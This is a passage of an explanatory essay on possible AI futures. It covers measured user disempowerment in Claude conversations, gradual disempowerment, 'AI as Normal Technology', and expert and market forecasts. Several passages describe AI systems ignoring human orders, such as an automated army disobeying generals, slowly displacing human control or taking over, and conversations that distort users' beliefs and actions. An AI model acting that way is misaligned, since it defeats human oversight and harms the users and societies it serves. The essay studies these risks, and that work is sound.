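- **Action distortion.** A user might ask Claude what to do at every step of a relationship and send its messages word for word.

The classifiers rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

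Actual harm was harder to detect. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to report it.

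Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential, but less likely when there were signs that they had acted against their values.

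These figures are approximate. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The figures also lack a comparison with advice from friends, horoscopes or internet forums, which can be just as misleading.

The study only indirectly supports a claim about whole societies. It shows that some people willingly hand over personal decisions and like the result, so a company that trained its AI to win approval might encourage the habit. It doesn't measure whether employers, courts or governments still need people. A person could lose all political influence without ever using a chatbot, and letting Claude write love letters doesn't stop anyone from voting or going on strike.

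Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured. They suggest the two might be linked, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well, but they did not test this. Better evidence would be data on how often managers and officials overrule the AI systems that advise them, and whether they do so less each year.

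### Honest advisers and legal control

*Gradual disempowerment*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes among its counter-arguments the hope that advanced AI might help people solve the problem. If developers manage to build trustworthy AI, voters could ask it where their country was heading and get an honest answer. That would remove much of the confusion in Christiano's "whimper" scenario.

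A warning doesn't remove the competition, though. An adviser might truthfully tell a company that society will lose control if every company automates, and that this company will go bankrupt if it alone refuses. To escape that position, companies or countries need an agreement that all of them will keep. Honest AI could also help them negotiate the terms and check compliance. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, as well as better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. The objection is therefore a good one as long as people have the power to act on what they learn. It also assumes that people will choose advisers that tell them unwelcome things, and the ratings of Claude's conversations give some reason to doubt that.

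Another objection is that people will still own the companies and elect the governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ownership may not be enough to keep people in power, citing a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, over several generations, and many kept their estates. Their decline shows that one group of owners can lose power, but it doesn't show that human owners in general will.

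Legal control is most useful if AI systems obey the law. Christiano imagined generals giving an order that their automated army ignores. An obedient army would carry out the order, and a court's ruling against an AI company would take effect as it does now. The company's owners would also keep their power, and the likelier problem would be that a few owners have far more power than everyone else.

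Even then, people may have to give up more each year to use their legal control. 80,000 Hours describes a corporate board that overrules its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. Arvenia's parliament was in a similar position when it considered bringing back human officials. People might still use their control for something they value enough, as voters do when they accept slower growth in return for cleaner air.

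### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the most detailed criticism of the gradual accounts in his paper *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat technology as if it advanced on its own, include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and portray the public as onlookers while society slides towards disaster. Judging from history, he thinks people would fight back.

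This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do provide a mechanism. They argue that organisations that replace people outcompete those that don't. They also consider regulation, protest and cultural resistance, and explain why each might fail. But they don't show whether these defences would weaken faster than people would start to object, and the outcome depends on that.

In a simple model, the force of a general strike is the share of essential work that people still do, multiplied by the share of those people who are willing to strike. The model assumes that willingness rises in step with automation, so when AI does 10% of the work, 10% of the remaining workers strike and stop 9% of all essential work. At 50% automation, strikers stop 25%. At 90%, they stop only 9%, although 90% of the remaining workers have joined. Under these assumptions, a strike has the most force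 at 50% automation and loses force after that, even though willingness to strike keeps rising.

Jedlička's most valuable idea is that people may act before the harm arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' false belief that a bank is failing can make it fail. If 40% of workers were willing to strike when AI did only 10% of the work, a strike would stop 36% of all work, more than at any point in the first version of the model. Widespread alarm about disempowerment by AI could thus prevent it.

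Jedlička gives better evidence that people will resist than that they will win. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios still needed them, which fits the idea that resistance works best early. He also notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations.

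Some of the mechanisms in Jedlička's paper make gradual disempowerment more likely. One is lock-in, which he illustrates with Britain's Gauge Act of 1846. The act settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, a choice that is hard to reverse once a country has built around it. A government that had rebuilt its offices around AI might find them just as hard to change. Another mechanism is attachment. People who grow up with AI companions may come to defend them, and Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing a movement against it. Others may rebel against machines that seem to limit their freedom.

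His point about differences between countries is stronger. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere at the same time or in the same way. Citizens of one country could see what had happened in another and take precautions. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the cautious countries will fall behind, but that takes time, and a large bloc such as the EU could probably lag in some areas without serious harm.

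Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people might lose influence gradually for a long time before an upheaval interrupts the process. He doesn't claim to offer a predictive model. He gives good reasons to expect conflict instead of a smooth decline, but leaves open which side would prevail.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to quantify the decline. In his model, governments concentrate on visible crises, lose the experts who could plan further ahead, and end up relying on AI that still pursues outdated values. People pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 with safeguards. These estimates come from simulated institutions, not data on real ones, so they depend on the model's assumptions and are weak evidence of when people might lose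 influence.

### Dystopia, existential catastrophe or both

How people live determines whether the end state is a dystopia, but whether it is an existential catastrophe depends mainly on whether humanity can recover. Kasirzadeh defines existential risk in the usual way, as the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

Permanent relative disempowerment could be a catastrophe without clearly being a dystopia. People might be richer and healthier than their grandparents but have no real say in how their society is run. They would be better off on one of the four points that distinguish a dystopia and worse off on another. Kulveit and colleagues would call this an existential catastrophe, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own goals.

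Not everyone would consider this loss of influence bad. 80,000 Hours notes that a society managed by benevolent AI could look like a utopia, and that people might choose to leave the future to AI systems they consider worthy successors. It matters a great deal whether they make that choice knowingly and can reverse it.

Absolute disempowerment would be a dystopia for as long as a recognisable civilisation lasted, because most people would struggle to meet basic needs and would have no say. It would also be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, but not if people regained control after, say, fifty years. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in extinction.

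In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a dystopia of mass surveillance and unemployment comes first, followed by blackouts and collapse. An irreversible collapse would be an existential catastrophe, but it would also end the dystopia, because an AI dystopia requires a civilisation.

Arvenia begins as a comfortable country whose people are losing influence, and it moves towards dystopia once rents rise faster than the allowance. It has also suffered a catastrophe if its people can no longer take back control, even if they are willing to accept the hardship involved.

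## The view that AI is a normal technology

People can lose jobs or influence to AI only if employers, courts and governments use it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, expect this adoption to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor also call those technologies "normal" because they changed society enormously but slowly, and under human control.

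Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the view that AI is a normal technology as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. They consider it the median outcome but assign no probabilities. This future differs from AI-Fizzle, in which AI progress stalls, because they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They doubt, however, that capabilities set the pace of social change.

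### From invention to diffusion

The argument adapts the theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing it into a product and using it. They later divided use into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. The examples in the table come from slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

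| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing is expensive |
| Products | An AI code editor | Products must be reliable, and much of what an organisation knows is unwritten |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to change their habits and learn where a tool fails |
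| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Organisations, laws and professional norms have to change, often together |

In fields where mistakes can do serious harm, the second stage alone can take decades. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so its test results relied partly on information that arrives too late to help. Self-driving cars show the same problem on a larger scale. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but cars took more than twenty years because they had to improve on real roads, where safety limits how much faster each round of learning can go.

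The main example of slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors, arranged them in the order of the work and built new factories around production lines. They also had to hire and train people differently, and each industry had to find out by experiment what worked.

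The slowest stage limits the whole process. Suppose a new drug takes four years in the laboratory and six in clinical trials. If AI speeds up the laboratory work 100 times, the total falls from ten years to just over six. Speeding up that work another ten times saves only about two more weeks.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because AI can help companies reorganise, which electric motors could not do. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and train staff. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start. Reorganisation might therefore take much less than 40 years where most of the delay comes from doing such work. Better AI does less to shorten the wait for patients' results, a regulator's approval or a new law.

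### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject both forecasts

Models of an intelligence explosion describe how fast AI software might improve. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the fastest of these projections and still deny that a singularity follows, because a system cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. In their September 2025 restatement, they wrote that this was why they had barely discussed recursive self-improvement. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

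They also reject the usual picture of superintelligence. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which people have always gained through tools. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI could be the more intelligent of the two.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, answers with the history of chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one computer, and for years such teams beat computers playing alone. By about 2013 the person had nothing left to contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation. But the reply points out that slow calculation was not what held people back in predicting protein shapes or proving theorems, and AI has since solved important open problems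 in mathematics. The objection is strong where answers can be right or wrong. In politics or management, people also supply the goals, which skill cannot replace. Still, once a supervisor no longer improves the result, a company saves money by removing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will keep people in control because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They prefer audits, alarms that call in a person, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access to having a person approve every decision. If every decision needed approval, reviewers would start approving things without checking them, or their employers would lose to less careful rivals. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does so. Their evidence includes self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence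 after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

The theory of gradual disempowerment holds that competition will push people out and reduce their influence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulation ended similar races to cut corners in meatpacking, mining and aviation, where people could trace injuries to a product. They admit that regulation has worked less well for social media, because researchers still dispute which harms the platforms cause and regulators acted slowly. Their reply is only a partial answer, since a population's loss of influence would be even harder to trace to any one product.

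*AI as Normal Technology* does not forecast dystopia either, because it holds that people can still steer AI at every stage between invention and everyday use. But it expects AI to amplify the existing problems of capitalist societies, including inequality, mass job losses in some occupations, entrenched bias, concentrated power, mass surveillance and damage to democracy and the free press. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, these dangers matter far more than a machine takeover, though they are unlikely to be existential. Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, these harms do not depend on cyberattackers.

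That list covers three of the four features that Aaronson and Barak attributed to AI-Dystopia. The fourth is that people lose the power to refuse orders, a power that depends mainly on soldiers and police. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay is a much better reply to the economic case for dystopia than to the political one.

### How drastic measures could backfire

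People who fear superintelligence often want to keep powerful AI in few hands. Governments could license developers, restrict chip exports, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "nonproliferation" and expect it to cause the harms that other people fear.

The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" starts from the fact that many organisations already know how to build capable models, and that the cost keeps falling. A government that wanted to restrict this work to a few licensed companies would need ever more intrusive enforcement, and those companies would gain market power. Much of the economy would run on the same two or three models, so one flaw could expose everyone, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Whoever controlled those models, whether a company or a state, would hold the concentrated power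 that makes a dystopia possible.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but not this one. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he thought that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and that AI has no such bottleneck. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that relied on restrictions would have to keep tightening them. They saw the Pentagon's action against Anthropic as an early example of such control.

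Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding flaws in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully. These measures would help no matter who the attacker is or which model the attacker uses.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede two points that weaken their case. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion protects an accountant's job better than it protects a hospital's computers. And American governments have done little to build resilience, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A president can order some restrictions alone, so these are more likely to happen, though they may be worse policy.

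The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" also depends on its forecast. The paper acknowledges that the open models it favours could help release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is coming. It therefore recommends starting with steps that make sense in either case, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more openness from developers.

### The restatements of 2025 and 2026

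Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long chain of causes separates what AI can do from its effects on society, and that most benefits and harms arise when people deploy it. Neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against this thesis. When interest in the essay jumped after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they had misunderstood it. Many readers also took "normal" to mean unimportant, but Narayanan and Kapoor said that "normal" effects can be strange and unforeseen, as the spread of AI companions has been, and that *AI as Technology* would have been a more accurate title.

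This makes the thesis harder to test, because only changes in companies, laws and working life count against it, and those take years to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale".

In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out its four theses:

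- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
- The speed of human and organisational change limits this transformation more than AI's capabilities do.
- Existing institutions keep society stable but need serious reform.
- Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, now the most neglected, should be central.

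They place these views on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. The top left contains people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI's capabilities because they see no other protection. The bottom right contains people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL belongs at the top right, a position its founders think few people share.

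Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine. People at the top left predict that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and people at the bottom right reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but ask whether computer simulations and regulatory reform could shorten them.

Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their tone most on AI research. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. Now measuring progress towards it is first on their research agenda, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In May 2026 they had already accepted, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, mounting evidence that AI agents can work alone for very long periods on certain tasks. They still see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones such as research, and they still hold that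 people and institutions set the pace. Their original essay also called AI potentially transformative, so their main concession is that they now treat self-improvement as a real possibility that needs monitoring.

### Has adoption been slow?

The 2025 essay questioned whether AI was spreading faster than earlier technologies. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. But most people used generative AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, and trying a computer had cost far more.

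Later adoption figures support the critics. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also found that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, see the same acceleration in digital technologies generally.

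Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can have access to a new ability without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. They believe adoption feels like a tsunami because new abilities now reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Lambert's *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026) called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" in September, and in November the historian of technology Lee Vinsel described its adoption as so normal that it was boring.

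The critics are right about early adoption, but their figures don't show how fast organisations adapt, the stage that took factories decades. Software is the best evidence that this stage can also go quickly. The 2025 essay said that AI's impact on real-world software engineering "appears to be modest", but that assessment is now out of date. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* reports that, a year later, some companies wrote very little code by hand, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written about 90% of its own code. Hospitals and courts will probably take longer to adapt, because programmers need no licence, can test their work within seconds and tend to like new tools.

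### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the limit in both, because so many of the remaining failures are due to chance.

The prediction about forecasting now looks doubtful. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions about future events. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

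ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, supports the same conclusion. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which runs a team of superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The institute accepts that this makes the comparison less reliable, a problem the Metaculus result doesn't have.

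Strictly, the prediction still stands, because the bots have matched the professionals but not outperformed them. If people really are close to the limit of how well anyone can forecast, the bots should level off near the professionals' scores. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, doubts that the bots have reached their ceiling. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he notes that some of their remaining flaws are as basic as failing to read certain web pages, and that they can do a week of human research in half an hour. A clear lead for the bots over the next year or two would refute both the prediction and the reasoning behind it.

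The evidence on persuasion is much weaker. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But changing one's mind in a debate is harmless, and the prediction is about persuading people to do things that harm them. The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, which are grave but don't show that AI is better at such persuasion than a skilled human manipulator, so this prediction remains untested.

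### What "normal" leaves open

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the change will be slow, it could be bad for most people. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a slow change can still be unlike any before it, because AI can replace human thought, which earlier tools assisted. The education writer Audrey Watters rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

Past technological revolutions were also less comforting than the word "normal" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the Industrial Revolution brought crowded cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation. British wages lagged behind output for decades, and many workers who lived through the early part did not live to see the benefits. An AI dystopia requires no greater change than that, so a "normal" AI revolution could be one. The case for slow diffusion is therefore a stronger argument against a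 singularity than against a dystopia.

Slow change gives governments time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger safety nets, and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. But factories took forty years to benefit from electricity, which is a whole working life. Someone who loses their occupation at the start of such a transition needs help then, before the benefits appear and while there is little new wealth to tax.

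## What experts and forecasters expect

Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Aaronson and Barak put probabilities on the futures they described. The most direct attempt to do so is *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site that scores its users for accuracy. In October 2025 the combined forecast of 245 people was 29.9% for Futurama, 26.3% for AI-Dystopia, 18.3% for Singularia, and about 25% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together.

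On another site, Manifold, people bet with play money. In one market there, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, AI-Dystopia stood at only 9% in December 2025. In a second, *Which AI future will we get?*, it fell from 31% when 44 people had traded to 18% after 55 had and 9% after 69 had.

| | Metaculus, mid-2025 | Manifold, first market | Manifold, second market, 44 traders | Manifold, second market, 55 traders | Manifold, second market, 69 traders |
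|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 5% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 18% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 23% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 22% | 9% | 30% |

Metaculus forecasters rated AI-Dystopia likelier than Singularia but less likely than the two singularities combined (36.5%). Whether they considered dystopia or singularity likelier therefore depends on whether "singularity" means only the good outcome or every runaway. They also thought that if AI transforms society and civilisation remains recognisable, a good result is only slightly likelier than a bad one.

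The Manifold prices are much weaker evidence, because hardly anyone has a reason to correct them. Both markets run until 2150. Someone who thought dystopia had a 26% chance could buy at 9% and expect to almost triple their stake, but over 124 years that is a return of less than 1% a year. Betting on where the price will go next makes more sense, as one user told another who asked what the point of betting was. Small trades can also move the price. Between the readings of 31% and 9%, users of the second market traded only about 3,100 units of play money, when Manifold was offering each new user 1,000.

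Both markets also need someone to judge the outcome. Manifold's moderators will resolve the first in 2150 according to their own opinions. The creator of the second calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide, so those probabilities would help determine the outcome they are supposed to predict. A correct bet on Paperclipalypse would be worthless because nobody would be left to collect. One user remarked, probably as a joke, that a dystopia would force the market to resolve as Singularia, but a regime that punishes dissent would make an honest verdict difficult.

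The Metaculus question has milder versions of these problems. It resolves on 1 January 2050, so forecasters get no early feedback, and someone will then have to judge whether life has become markedly worse. Forecasters also have to choose one scenario for that date, although a dystopia in 2040 could have turned into something else by then. The forecast is best read as the opinion of 245 forecasting enthusiasts who in 2025 did not find an AI dystopia far-fetched.

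### The LEAP panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions, most of which will have checkable answers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in that round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy think tank researchers. Three rounds between April and July 2026 covered AI's overall impact, dangers and benefits.

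In the first of these, from 20 April to 11 May, panelists rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity, which Silver counts as a technology of the century. They gave 24% to the next level, which includes agriculture, and 11% to the top level, which stands for the rise of humans, so the two higher levels together also got 35%. An AI dystopia needs a change of roughly the first size, and a singularity needs a larger one. By this measure, experts thought changes of these two sizes equally likely by 2040. But the scale doesn't measure whether the change is good or bad, and agriculture took thousands of years to transform the world, so some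 panelists who chose that level may not have had a singularity in mind.

The institute also asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Some 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. But about two thirds of experts and of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 72.7% of experts thought it would make people better at solving problems.

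The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of AI risks that panelists made from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. For other questions, panelists had to assume slow or rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios much like those Karger and colleagues gave their economists.

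The round from 16 June to 7 July covered the benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The table combines median expert forecasts from the last two rounds.

| | Recent figure | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
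| American life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $21 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | – | 2% | 10% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert also expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Growth in poorer countries would stay close to 6%. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and so deprive poor countries of the way they have usually caught up.

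The panel expected little change in happiness, however. When pollsters ask people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average answer is 5.44. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, regardless of how fast AI advanced. Panelists who expected no improvement, or a decline, said the new wealth would not be widely shared and people might lose their sense of purpose.

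These forecasts do not describe a dystopia. If life became markedly worse for most people, the average rating should fall, and longer lives and faster growth suggest improvement. But these measures could miss a decline in most people's lives. Panelists pointed out that the rating hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic, so it might not register a slow loss of freedom or security either. Growth and life expectancy are averages, so both can rise while a majority falls behind. Karger and colleagues' economists, for instance, expected total output to grow much faster than the median household's income.

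The experts also saw a substantial chance that authoritarian government, one feature of a dystopia, would spread if AI progress is rapid. Among the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies only China and Russia as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries in the group to stay at about two through 2040. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that three would. Panelists who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

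Foreign policy specialists are pessimistic about the institutions that might prevent harm from AI. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 of them about the world in 2035. More than 80% expected countries to govern AI in fragmented ways, and only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with it. That is a bad sign for anyone relying on new laws, but courts have lagged behind most new technologies and still limited some of the damage.

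### Why the 25% and the 10% measure different things

Under rapid progress, experts saw a 25% chance of two more authoritarian great economies and a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. These figures don't show that experts consider dystopia two and a half times as likely as disaster.

The first forecast is for 2040 and the second is for 2100. The same experts gave a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050, which is closer to 2040 and makes the gap between the estimates wider. But a risk that is small in any decade can add up over a century, and the institute did not publish a matching forecast for democracies in 2100.

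The events also differ greatly in size. The two countries could contain about 1% of the world's people, if they were Italy and Canada, or more than a fifth, if they were India and the United States. The catastrophe would kill over 800 million people within five years. It counts only if AI is the direct cause, while a democracy's turn to authoritarianism counts even if it has little to do with AI.

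Neither event is a whole scenario. Two countries could lose their democracy while most people elsewhere live better than before. A war fought with obedient machines could kill a tenth of humanity without any AI improving itself, and survivors might rebuild a recognisable civilisation. The figures also leave out a singularity that goes well. Both events could happen in the same future, so adding the percentages would count some futures twice.

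It is safer to compare each figure with its own baseline. Rapid progress raises the experts' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 10%. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe of that size from any cause, including war and pandemics, at 15%. Experts expect the number of authoritarian great economies to stay roughly stable in the baseline case, but see a serious chance that it would double under rapid progress. They therefore think the conditions for a singularity would also make some dystopian outcomes likelier, and their forecasts cannot settle which of the two deserves more worry.

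### What AI researchers have told surveyors

LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, while Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers, in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. The best-known round is from 2023, when her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied.

Nearly every respondent divided 100% among five long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. Nearly all also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Across three versions of this question, the median was either 5% or 10%. About two thirds of respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. More than half thought substantial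 or extreme concern was justified about AI worsening inequality and helping authoritarian rulers control people.

Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear what sort of disaster respondents had in mind, and that some of them mentioned harms other than extinction. A dictatorship that can never fall might count as permanent and severe disempowerment, so part of the 5% estimate may cover dystopias.

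Some researchers object to the survey's approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Grace replies that half of respondents had to think about everyday risks such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction.

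A team at University College London avoided the problem by asking over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that existential risk was not the typical answer. Only 3% named it, a figure Intelligibberish used in the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The headline misreads the result, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The two surveys are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that researchers take the worst outcomes seriously but worry more often about dystopian harms.

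More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In an earlier survey, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should (Tech Brew, 2025). The difference may reflect growing alarm, but the questions were not the same. Wanting to slow down also doesn't necessarily mean expecting a bad outcome. Someone who thinks a good outcome is 90% likely could reasonably want more time to deal with the other 10%.

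### Personal odds from inside the industry

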